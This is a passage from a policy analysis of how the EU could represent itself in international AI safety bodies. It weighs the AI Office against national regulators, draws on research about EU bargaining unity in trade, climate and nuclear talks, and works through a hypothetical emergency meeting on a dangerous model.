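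National regulators acted a few hours before EASA, but the gap did no lasting harm. The later review depended on EASA's engineers, who knew enough about flight controls to question the Americans' conclusions. The AI Office has a small safety unit and would struggle to provide that kind of scrutiny for every new frontier model. Unlike EASA, it also cannot conclude technical arrangements in its own name.

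### Where the AI bodies differ

Under the AI Act, if a national regulator restricts an AI product and another country's regulator objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. Because this procedure starts only after a regulator has imposed a restriction, the Commission can't use it to make a reluctant regulator act, as the European Data Protection Board did with Ireland's regulator in the Meta case.

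| European body | Independent of the Commission? | Own legal personality? | If it disagrees with a national regulator | At work since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB banking supervision | Yes | Yes, as part of the ECB | Can take over a smaller euro-area bank | 2014 |
| European Data Protection Board | Yes | Yes | Can take a binding vote in cross-border cases | 2018 |
| Commission's competition department | No | No | Can take over the case | 1962 |
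| European Medicines Agency | Partly, as the Commission takes the final decision | Yes | Committee votes, and the Commission can bind all countries | 1995 |
| EU Aviation Safety Agency | Partly, as the Commission must approve its arrangements abroad | Yes | Commission can end an unjustified national measure | 2003 |
| AI Office | No | No | Decides on models and some products; on others, the Commission can only review restrictions | 2024 |
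| AI Board | Partly, as the AI Office is its secretariat | No | Can only advise | 2024 |

Lawmakers could change most of these features in a single amendment, but regulators would still need years of practice working together. The Data Protection Board got its binding vote in 2018, after national privacy regulators had met in an advisory working party for more than 20 years. By then they had argued about Google and Facebook many times and knew fairly well how each other's offices worked. The AI Board's members have had much less to argue about. The main duties for many high-risk products do not apply until December 2027, so until then national AI regulators will have few such cases to compare with each other or with regulators in countries such as Japan and Canada.

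## Does speaking with one voice give the Union more influence?

Costa wanted Europe to speak with one voice about Ukraine, and Tanács, the Hungarian minister, wanted it to act as one on AI. Both assumed that Europeans get more of what they want when they are united. Political scientists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly on trade, climate and foreign policy, and their results are mixed.

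Unity could give the Union more influence. Access to the whole EU market, with about 450 million people, is worth far more to a foreign company than access to Denmark alone. If member governments act together, a foreign power can't reward one of them for blocking the rest. Other countries also know whom to blame if Europe breaks a promise.

But speaking with one voice also has drawbacks. Governments that disagree may settle on a position so weak or vague that it achieves little. Their negotiator may have to ask for new instructions whenever another country makes an unexpected offer, and coordinating with each other leaves Europeans less time to persuade Brazil or India. If a single delegate replaces several national ones, Europe may also lose votes and speaking time.

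Researchers usually measure influence by comparing the final agreement with what the EU asked for. This is reasonable, but it overstates the influence of a negotiator who asks for little.

### When a veto helps

*What Single Voice?* (Meunier 2000) models how the EU's internal rules affect its trade bargaining and applies the model to three disputes with the United States. Suppose the United States wants the Europeans to cut their farm subsidies. France will accept a cut of 10 percent, Germany 20 and the Netherlands 40. If each country has a veto, the Americans can get at most 10 percent, but if two of the three can decide, the limit rises to 20. The veto makes the Europeans tougher bargainers, though it also makes a deal less likely. Close supervision of the negotiator has a similar effect, because the other side can easily believe an official who plainly has no authority to offer more. The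 economist Thomas Schelling had already described in 1960 how being unable to concede can help a negotiator.

Negotiators tend to dislike limits on their freedom to bargain. Hugo Paemen, who led the European team in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, complained that the governments' meetings in Brussels revealed the least he could accept and that he could not move quickly in the final hours.

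Europe's voting rules have less effect on the result when the Europeans are the ones demanding change. If they want the United States to open a market, for example, American officials can refuse. The rules mainly affect whether the Europeans make the demand, since under unanimity one government friendly to Washington can block it.

The farm talks in the Uruguay Round come closest to an experiment, because the Europeans changed their rules halfway through. In November 1992 two commissioners with fairly wide discretion agreed at Blair House in Washington to cut the volume of subsidised farm exports by 21 percent. France objected, and over the next year it persuaded the other governments to supervise the Commission closely and to approve the final result by consensus. The United States had refused to reopen the deal but gave way in December 1993, and the new terms let the Europeans export eight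 million more tons of grain.

The market and the subject stayed the same, so the stricter rules probably made a difference. But France and the United States also had new governments by then, Germany had moved towards the French position, and the American negotiators' special authority from Congress was about to expire. Most European governments also didn't want the change, since only Ireland had joined France in asking to reopen the deal. Meunier measures Europe's bargaining power by how little the other side gets, so a "stronger" Europe here largely means that France got its way.

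In a dispute over public contracts, majority voting protected the Europeans from American attempts to divide them. A 1990 law gave European suppliers a 3 percent price advantage in sectors such as energy and telecoms, partly as leverage against American rules that favoured American suppliers. In June 1993 US officials revealed that Germany had quietly agreed to ignore the law for telecoms. But Germany could not repeal the law by itself. In 1994 the United States accepted several European demands, while the Europeans withdrew their offer on telecoms, the main American aim.

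The Europeans had no common negotiator in aviation. Britain, France and Germany resisted American plans to deregulate transatlantic flights, so in 1992 the United States made a deal with the Netherlands and then approached other small countries, hoping that competition would force the large ones to follow. These deals had weakened the Commission's position by the time it got a limited mandate to negotiate in 1996, but they could still benefit the countries that signed them. The Dutch airline KLM, for example, had wanted the new routes.

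### United, but not strong enough

By 2014 researchers had collected many cases in which a united EU achieved little. *Speaking with a Single Voice* (da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier, 2014), the introduction to a collection of studies on the question, defines the EU as cohesive if its members agree on one message and present it with one voice, without any of them breaking away. The collection includes cases where cohesion helped, made no difference or did harm.

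da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier's collection has a chapter on trade that compares two negotiations in which the Europeans were united. They did well against Mexico, a much smaller economy, but not in the Doha Round of the World Trade Organization, where they faced countries about as powerful as themselves. The comparison is good evidence that unity isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about why, because a negotiation between two parties differs from one among more than a hundred in many ways besides the balance of power.

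### Copenhagen and Paris

The EU largely failed at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in 2009 and did fairly well at the one in Paris in 2015. In Copenhagen it wanted an ambitious, binding treaty to follow the Kyoto Protocol. *The European Union at the Copenhagen Climate Negotiations* (Groen and Niemann, 2013) describes how vague wording in the EU's agreed position hid serious disagreements. Italy and Poland opposed raising the EU's promised emissions cut from 20 to 30 percent. Eastern European governments wanted to keep emission rights left over from the collapse of communist-era industry. EU governments also couldn't agree on how much to pay poorer countries.

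The EU's negotiators could not depart from their common position unless every member government agreed, and they had no fallback. When the talks moved up to heads of government, the British, French and German leaders sidelined the Swedish prime minister and the Commission president, who were supposed to represent the EU. On the last evening, the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and China agreed on the Copenhagen Accord without the EU.

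More unity might not have saved the European plan, because neither the United States nor China wanted what the EU was asking for. Groen and Niemann attribute the plan's failure mainly to the positions of the other large countries. The United States offered to cut emissions by 17 percent from their 2005 level, and China offered only to emit less for each unit of economic output.

By 2015 the EU had dropped its demand for binding targets set from above and accepted an agreement that the United States and China could support, under which each country chooses its own target and submits to international review. Parker and Karlsson (2017) also credit the EU with building a "High Ambition Coalition" that put pressure on the large emitters. It helped secure a rule that countries update their plans every five years, rather than every ten as some had wanted. *The European Union and the Paris Agreement*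 (Oberthür and Groen, 2017) likewise attributes the EU's success to more modest aims and coalition-building, but adds that relations between China and the United States made it easier.

The way the EU was represented can hardly explain the difference, because the presidency, the Commission and the lead negotiators shared the work at both summits. The biggest change on the European side was that the EU asked for less, which also makes Paris look better on the usual measure. According to Parker and Karlsson, the national pledges made before Paris would still have allowed at least 2.7 degrees of warming.

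The two researchers also surveyed participants at eight summits. The share who recognised the EU as a leader fell from 62 percent in 2008 to 46 percent in Copenhagen. In Paris, more participants named the United States than the EU. Yet the EU got much more of what it wanted there than in Copenhagen, so a delegation can evidently be effective without being the one most often seen as a leader.

### One message, several voices

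Gjovalin Macaj and Kalypso Nicolaïdis went further in the 2014 collection and questioned whether one voice should be the aim. In *Beyond the paradigm of unity*, Macaj (2025) restates their idea of "strategic disunity", that governments that can't agree should coordinate several different positions instead of doing nothing. During a conflict, for example, one government might keep talking to a side that another has condemned, so that Europe has some influence however the conflict ends. Macaj also argues that requiring unanimity invites the manipulation that unity is supposed to prevent, since an outsider can block all the others by winning over one government.

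Macaj's *The Diminishing Returns of EU Collective Foreign Policy* found, in a case study of the UN Human Rights Council, that the burden of agreeing on, negotiating and promoting common positions far outweighed the benefits. Unity can also cause resentment. Morari's *Why we should move away from the 'single voice mantra'* mentions recent clashes over Ukraine in the UN General Assembly, in which other countries accused a united EU of bullying.

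Much of this criticism is about foreign policy, where each government normally has a veto, so it applies more to military AI than to rules for commercial models. Strategic disunity is also hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement. Nothing in the two AI declarations of autumn 2026 suggests that their different European signatures were a planned division of labour, though they could have been.

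Jagdhuber and Kaunert (2017), in *One mandate, many voices?*, tried to separate the effect of what the Europeans say from the effect of how many of them say it. They studied four subjects at one conference, the 2015 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that the voting rules and the EU's way of coordinating stayed the same. They compared speeches and working papers with the draft final document and interviewed European diplomats.

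On the peaceful use of nuclear energy, where countries did not disagree sharply, the Europeans all called for high safety standards and got most of what they wanted. On inspections, they faced strong opposition, and they agreed on the message but put it differently. Britain stressed the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons, while Poland gave equal weight to disarmament and peaceful uses. Both camps got some of their wording into the draft. On disarmament, Britain and France clashed with Austria and Ireland, and nobody obtained their main demands. The Europeans did worst on a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. They repeated the same agreed language in speech after speech, and the draft followed the Arab states' plan almost completely.

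Jagdhuber and Kaunert conclude that a common message helps, but that delivering it as a bloc can harden opposition on an already divisive subject. The Middle East case is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The European message offered no way out of a long deadlock, so it might have failed however many people had delivered it. The conference also never adopted the draft, because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected it over the Middle East.

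### One delegate or five?

Whether Europe would do better with one delegate or several depends partly on how an organisation takes decisions. Imagine an AI treaty body with 41 members, five of them EU countries. It is voting on whether to make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. Of the 36 other members, 17 support the rule and 19 oppose it. Four of the EU countries support it and one opposes it.

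| How the Europeans vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They decide their position by majority, and all five votes go in favour | 22 | 19 | Rule passes |
| Each government votes as it likes | 21 | 20 | Rule passes |
| They need unanimity, cannot agree and all abstain | 17 | 19 | Rule fails |
| A single European seat with one vote replaces the five, and votes in favour | 18 | 19 | Rule fails |

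The result depends on how many votes the Europeans have and how they settle their own disagreements, not on whether one official or five cast the five votes. With a second European government opposed, the rule would fail by 20 votes to 21 if each government voted freely, but would still pass by 22 to 19 if the Europeans decided a common position by majority.

If the body needed consensus, five votes would be worth no more than one, because any member could block the rule. The Europeans would have to win over all 19 opponents, plus their own dissenter. A delegate who can manage six serious conversations a day would need more than three days to see the 19. Five delegates could do it in one day, even if coordination meetings took up a third of their time. A single delegate with four good deputies could do the same, so Europe would need enough people but not necessarily five separate delegations.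 On the last night, the delegates' mandate could matter more than their number. If the chair proposed a week instead of 72 hours, delegates with strict instructions would have to phone home for approval, whether there were one or five.

A common mandate has fewer advantages in a technical group without votes, such as the Network. Suppose its members are discussing how long testers should let an AI agent work on a task before stopping it. Five European teams could each try a different limit, compare their results and change their minds. A delegate instructed to defend one limit would contribute less, and might have to keep defending it after the results had shown it to be wrong. However, the five teams may recommend five different limits, which would be a nuisance for a developer that has to choose one.

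### What carries over to AI?

Each of these studies covers only a few cases, and none deals with AI. They also don't clearly separate the effects of unity from those of power. The EU is usually most united in trade, where it also has a huge market to offer, so its successes there could come from either. Governments may also find it easier to unite on subjects where outsiders mostly agree with them, as on nuclear safety in 2015. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that a more united EU always gets more of what it wants, but not to estimate how much influence a common AI delegation would add.

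Meunier's distinction between defending existing rules and demanding new ones probably applies to AI. Most of the leading developers are outside the Union, so in safety talks the Europeans will often be asking other governments to regulate companies that those governments have so far left fairly free. Unity can help get that request onto the agenda, but Washington can still refuse it. The talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention fit this pattern, since the Commission negotiated for the whole Union and still got less than it wanted on private companies. That is only one case, though, and the Commission could give way without losing much.

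The reverse applies if the United States asks the EU to relax the AI Act in return for lower tariffs. The EU would then be defending its own rules, as it did in the farm talks, and the Commission could resist pressure more easily if it could point to reluctant member governments.

The EU can also influence developers without negotiation. Companies sometimes follow European rules worldwide because making a separate version for Europe would cost too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". For AI models, the effect depends more on the AI Office's enforcement than on who represents the EU at summits. It also depends on whether the developer or Europe could more easily do without the other. A developer that withheld its best model from Europe would lose a rich market, but European companies might lose a tool they could not easily replace.

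Other governments could also try to divide the Europeans, as the Americans did over aviation. The United States might offer Spain's cybersecurity agency early access to a powerful model if Spain opposed a treaty on incident reports. Under qualified majority voting, Spain alone could not stop the EU from joining the treaty, but it could if the treaty counted as security policy.

Finally, the failure in Copenhagen suggests that a mandate for AI talks should include a fallback position. For example, the governments might tell the Commission to seek compulsory testing of frontier models before release, while the United States and China are willing to discuss only a hotline for AI emergencies. If the Commission had no instructions on hotlines, others could again settle the agreement without the Europeans. The governments would have to agree on the fallback beforehand. They would also have to keep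 it secret, which Paemen's experience in the Uruguay Round suggests would be difficult.

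## Could one European voice work in AI safety talks while national regulators keep their powers?

European governments may have to choose their representatives before they have agreed on what to ask for. On 3 December 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters in Ottawa that a global AI safety board has to start very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). If it does, Europe will soon need someone to represent it on the board.

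### Canada's board and the European seats

Solomon wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before developers release them. He raised the idea with his G7 counterparts in September, a few days after talking to G20 countries about AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. In the FSB, finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies watch for dangers to the financial system. Nobody had set up or announced an AI version at the time, L'Écho de Laval reported.

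In April 2026 the FSB was collecting information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, a frontier model, and planned to share the findings with a wider network of regulators and central bankers, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials still had "work to do" to judge how serious the danger was compared with others. Regulators can evidently start pooling what they know about a model in the month its developer presents it. But the FSB's recommendations are not binding, and it does not examine financial products before banks sell them. To stop a release, Canada's board would therefore need powers or access that the FSB, on which it is based, lacks.

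Five EU countries (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the FSB, as do the European Commission and the European Central Bank. The FSB works by consensus, as the Basel Committee does. If Canada copied this membership, the other 22 EU countries would depend on the Commission to speak for them. Solomon and Carney did not address European seats in their reported remarks.

European advisers have also said little about this. On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies and non-European actors that develop them. They also recommend international cooperation and learning from near misses, but in the abstract they don't say who should cooperate on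 Europe's behalf. The November open letter supporting Canada's board came from three think tanks and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. In Uuk's summary, they want the EU to check developers' claims for itself, such as how much computing power a model took to train, but don't say who should sit on the board.

The think tank CFG argues in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* that neither the Commission alone nor the member states individually could carry out everything the paper proposes. That implies a division of labour, but it leaves open who would explain the result to other countries, such as Canada.

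Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. She may have meant organisations within the Union or worldwide. Either way, she seems to expect national bodies to keep working internationally, which does not fit well with a single European seat held by her own officials.

Hosts largely decided which Europeans signed the early AI declarations, and the founders of a new board will draw up a membership list before anyone in Brussels has formally considered it. Governments that want a particular arrangement would therefore have to tell Canada now, although there is a case for leaving the question until the board exists.

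### Why the Commission is the obvious candidate

A foreign government worried about a frontier model wants to know what will happen to that model in Europe. Only the Commission can answer with authority, because it alone supervises such models, receives the developers' risk reports and can order a model off the market. A Dutch or Italian minister who promised to stop the sale of a dangerous model throughout Europe would be promising that the Commission would do it.

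National regulators would also lose very little if the Commission spoke for Europe about models, because the AI Act gives them no powers over models. They would still supervise most hiring tools and medical devices, regardless of who sat on Canada's board. The main loss from a single voice would be the freedom of national governments and testing institutes to say something different in public.

The Commission already acts as though it expects to lead. Von der Leyen promised in her State of the Union speech in September to cooperate more closely on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Tanács, the Hungarian minister who wants the EU to act as one, did not say who should speak for it, but his proposed team of experts would come from the EU rather than from national governments.

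However, the Commission's powers are least useful for the work Canada has in mind. The proposed board would evaluate models before release, and the AI Act largely exempts testing and development at that stage. The Commission gets some early warning, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, but it still can't send testers into a laboratory in San Francisco. For evaluations before release, the Europeans would have to offer technical skill and a reputation for keeping secrets, and France's institute may have as much of both as the AI Office. The argument for the Commission is much stronger once a model is on sale.

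### Objections and replies

Much of what governments know about dangerous models is secret, and member states hold most of those secrets. Under Article 346 TFEU, a member state may withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A Commission official could therefore assure Canada that a model was reasonably safe without knowing that French intelligence was watching criminals use it to attack a power company. France, Finland and the Netherlands accepted in the Paris declaration, published by Government.nl, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

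Supporters of a single voice can reply that the EU has long had rules for classified documents, and that Commission officials with security clearance can read whatever governments choose to give them. France could tell the Commission that the threat was real without revealing its source. This works only if governments pass on such warnings in time, and nobody can force them to. But five European delegates would have the same problem if four of them had not seen the French file. The problem is a good reason to put a national security official beside the European representative, but a weaker one for having several European positions.

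Critics can also point to the AI Office's size. Its safety unit has about 40 people, who would have to prepare for urgent meetings while supervising the developers. Axel Voss, an ally of von der Leyen in the European Parliament, has accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI, and he thinks its working methods don't suit such rapid developments. In a Politico podcast cited by Uuk, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. More meetings abroad are unlikely to help if the Commission is already struggling with its duties at home.

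Few member states have a team that tests frontier models, and the usual answer to a shortage of specialists is to pool them. Poland would gain more from a competent European delegation than from sending an official who has never run such a test. But the pool would draw on national regulators that are already short of staff. More money would solve most of this problem, so the objection is mainly to the AI Office's present budget.

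Money would not solve the Commission's conflict of interest, because the same commissioners ultimately answer for both enforcing the AI Act and negotiating tariffs with the United States. By late September they had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical risks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Uuk. If the United States offered lower tariffs on European cars, the Commission might be slower to fine an American developer, and outsiders might never learn why.

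Something like this happened in September 2025, when the Commission held back a fine on Google's advertising business. According to press reports, its trade commissioner had objected because of the tariff talks with Washington. The Commission still imposed the 2.95 billion euro fine within days. Both sides can cite the episode, since diplomacy delayed the fine but apparently didn't change the result.

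Defenders of the Commission can add that national governments have conflicts of interest too. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models in the AI Act, when France and Germany had domestic developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The Commission could also reduce the risk by forbidding its negotiators to discuss open cases and by publishing the reasons for its enforcement decisions. These measures would help, but the trade commissioner would still take part in the largest decisions, which the commissioners make together. A regulator independent of the Commission would be better protected from that influence.

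Finally, other countries may prefer to deal with national governments. Canada and Norway signed the Paris Call with three EU governments and no EU institution. By signing, Finland, one of the three, promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). National leaders may also have intelligence to offer in return.

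But a government that wants a model off the European market will still have to deal with Brussels, even if it prefers dealing with Helsinki. And what suits a partner may not suit Europe, as the American aviation deals of the 1990s showed. The signatures are also weak evidence of preferences, because Canada signed with whichever Europeans were ready that day. This matters most for the United States, where the Commission has made little progress. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, it has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump to support a global AI pact. Since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen has seen a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expects it to take time.

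### Four designs that existing bodies could run

The simplest design is for the Commission to act alone. It can already attend meetings and compare testing methods with foreign institutes without a new law. Under the Court's judgment on the Swiss contribution, however, it needs the Council's approval to sign even a non-binding policy commitment for the Union. Removing that condition would take a treaty change, which all 27 states would have to ratify. National regulators would keep their enforcement powers but lose influence over what the Commission says for Europe about their work. For instance, before the authorities that supervise hospital software had examined a model, the Commission might tell Canada's board that European hospitals could safely keep using it.

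Alternatively, the Commission could speak from a position agreed in the AI Board or the Council, which would also need only a change of practice. The Board's members know how the Act works in each country, but the Board meets only about four times a year and its opinions are not binding. The Council can adopt a position that governments then have a duty not to undermine. It would make sense for the Board to prepare the technical part and the Council to approve the whole position. National regulators would have to stop contradicting the agreed position abroad, but they could still decide how to apply the law to their own cases.

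The governments would first have to agree on a common position. CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) notes that the debate over AI's risks is becoming divisive. Ministers who disagree about whether a model could escape human control might give the Commission instructions as vague as the EU's position in Copenhagen.

Paired seats, as in the Network, would put the Commission beside national AI safety institutes. This needs no EU legislation either, only an invitation from the host. The Paris Call, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, recognises the Network's role in making test results comparable and available to countries in different regions. National regulators would give up nothing, but most wouldn't gain anything, because the seats would go to institutes and most member states have none in the Network. Smaller countries could share a seat,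 as eight Nordic and Baltic countries do at the International Monetary Fund, where one executive director represents them all.

The Union could also appoint lead negotiators for each topic, as its climate delegation does. A French engineer might handle tests of hacking ability, an AI Office official incident reports, and a Spanish regulator the products built on models. This would need no new law, and the treaties already provide for negotiating teams. Under Article 218(3) TFEU, the Council may appoint "the head of the Union's negotiating team". National regulators would keep their powers but lend some of their best people. If one of an authority's three AI specialists spent every other week in Ottawa, the authority would have less capacity to supervise companies at home. A negotiator lent by a national authority would also have to defend the European position even when that authority disagreed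 with it.

### How much power could a new agency have?

Creating a new EU agency for AI safety would be slow, because lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act and find a budget and a headquarters. For example, the Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, but the authority only started work in the summer of 2025 and will not directly supervise any bank before 2028.

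The Court of Justice has also limited how much power EU institutions may hand over to other bodies, in a 1958 ruling on the European Coal and Steel Community. The High Authority, which ran the Community, had let two bodies set up under Belgian private law manage a scheme that subsidised imports of scrap metal and charged steelmakers for the scrap they used. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled the High Authority's decision.

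The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the other body would then be making policy that the treaty had assigned to the institution. Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine. A strict reading would limit an AI agency to running tests, checking paperwork and advising the Commission.

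Britain asked the Court to apply the doctrine strictly in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12), decided in January 2014. The case concerned a 2012 law that let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), restrict short selling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Britain argued that deciding when to impose restrictions involved wide discretion and difficult economic judgments.

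Britain lost the case, and the Court found ESMA's powers precise enough for judges to review. ESMA could step in only if a threat to orderly markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It first had to consult the board that monitors risks to Europe's whole financial system, and its measures lapsed unless it renewed them at least every three months. The Court also accepted the Union's internal market power, which is the main legal basis for the AI Act, as a legal basis for ESMA's powers, although its Advocate General had advised against this.

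An AI law could follow the same pattern by letting an agency suspend a model for 30 days if the model passed a specified test of hacking ability and the agency had consulted the Scientific Panel. A power to ban any model whose risks "outweigh its benefits" would be much harder to defend, because the agency would decide how much danger Europeans should accept in return for better medicines or faster growth. The Meroni doctrine is therefore awkward to apply to AI, because the easiest power to delegate is one tied to an exact threshold, and developers and testers keep finding that exact thresholds go out of date.

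Lawmakers can get around part of the problem by letting the agency prepare a decision and the Commission endorse it. The EU does this with failing banks. When Spain's Banco Popular collapsed in June 2017, the agency responsible adopted a rescue plan, and the Commission endorsed it less than two hours later. In a 2024 judgment on that rescue, the Court treated the Commission's endorsement as the step that made the plan binding. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Commission would still take the final decision on a dangerous model, so the worry about trading enforcement for lower tariffs would remain.

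National regulators could gain power from an EU AI agency. National financial market regulators are the voting members of ESMA's main board. If an AI agency worked the same way, national AI regulators would get a vote on frontier models, which the AI Act now denies them, and the Commission would lose the most power. National regulators would lose power only if lawmakers also had the agency supervise the products they now oversee. The agency could probably make working arrangements with foreign AI testers, as the EU's aviation agency does with its foreign counterparts. A binding agreement would still go through the Council.

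### An urgent meeting on a Sunday

Suppose that Canada's board exists and its members have agreed on a danger threshold, which a model crosses by breaking into a power grid's control system without human help. On a Saturday morning, British testers report that an American developer's model has done this in a laboratory. The model has been on sale in Europe for two months. The chair calls a meeting for noon on Sunday. She asks the members what they know about real attacks and proposes that they all suspend access to the model within 72 hours.

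The Europeans know a lot about the model between them. The AI Office has the developer's confidential risk report. France's intelligence services know that a criminal group has already tried using the model against an electricity company. The Dutch regulator supervises a Dutch firm that sells maintenance software built on the model to grid operators in nine countries.

Sharing the risk report with an international board would be difficult, because the AI Act's exception for confidential information covers only foreign regulators. Canada's regulator could receive the report if it had a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission, but the exception would not cover the board's own staff. The quickest solution would be to ask the developer for permission on Saturday afternoon.

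Different rules apply to the French information. If France had passed it to the EU as a classified document, EU officials would need French consent to hand it on. The EU has agreements with Canada, Britain and the United States on protecting classified information, so it could send the document to those governments if France agreed. Sending it to the board would require a separate arrangement. France could instead warn the Canadians directly.

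The 72 hours would also cause trouble, because the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before restricting a model. EU law allows an exception when urgency makes that impossible, and a threat to power grids would be a good reason to use it. Even so, a delegate who promised on Sunday to suspend the model on Wednesday would be announcing the outcome of a case before it had started, and the developer's lawyers would quote the promise in court. A safer promise would be to open a case at once and decide by Wednesday. If the developer offered to pause the model, the Commission could make that offer legally binding.

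| Design | Who attends | Who instructs them | Secrets they can share | What they can promise on Sunday | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission alone | An AI Office official | The Commission | The risk report, if the developer agrees | An urgent case against the developer | The AI Office |
| Commission with an agreed position | The same official | The Commission, within the Council's position | The same, plus whatever governments release | An urgent case, and support for a joint text that the Council has approved | The AI Office for the model, national regulators for products |
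| Paired seats | The AI Office and national institutes | The Commission and each government separately | France can share its own intelligence | An urgent case from the Commission, technical help from the institutes | Each for its own part |
| Lead negotiators | The lead on cyberattacks, with an AI Office colleague | The Council | Whatever Paris and the developer release | The same as with an agreed position | The AI Office and national regulators |
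| New agency | The agency's director | The agency's board, and the Council on policy | The risk report, if the developer agrees or the new law allows it | A temporary suspension, if the legal test is met | The agency, with the Commission's endorsement where needed |

The delegate would struggle to get instructions in time under the two designs that rely on the Council. Ministers can vote in writing between meetings, but every government must normally agree before they use that procedure on an urgent matter. A single government could therefore delay the decision over the weekend, even if the others could outvote it on Monday. The Council could avoid this by adopting standing instructions, such as permission for the delegate to support any suspension of up to 30 days after a confirmed breach of the threshold.

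A joint statement is more awkward, because the Swiss judgment requires the Council to see the final text before anyone signs it for the Union. The Council might approve a standard text in advance, with a blank for the model's name. It is unclear whether the Court would accept that, or whether its judgment covers an unsigned statement from the chair.

With paired seats, the board could have the French warning by Saturday lunchtime, which might matter more than anything the Europeans said on Sunday. But the French institute might then call for an immediate suspension while the AI Office said it had to hear the developer first. Both would be right about their own responsibilities, and the chair would have to work out that only the AI Office could do what she was asking. A French lead negotiator might combine the two roles more neatly, provided her government released the information and the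 others trusted her to put the common position before French interests.

The agency would be fastest if lawmakers had written this exact threshold into its founding law. If the law described a slightly different test, the agency's director would have to call the Commission, much as the AI Office would.

If the Commission suspended the model on Wednesday, the Dutch firm's maintenance software might stop working in nine countries, possibly during a winter storm. The AI Office may not know which grid operators use the software or whether they have a substitute. National authorities are much more likely to know, so whoever speaks for Europe on Sunday should call them before agreeing to 72 hours.
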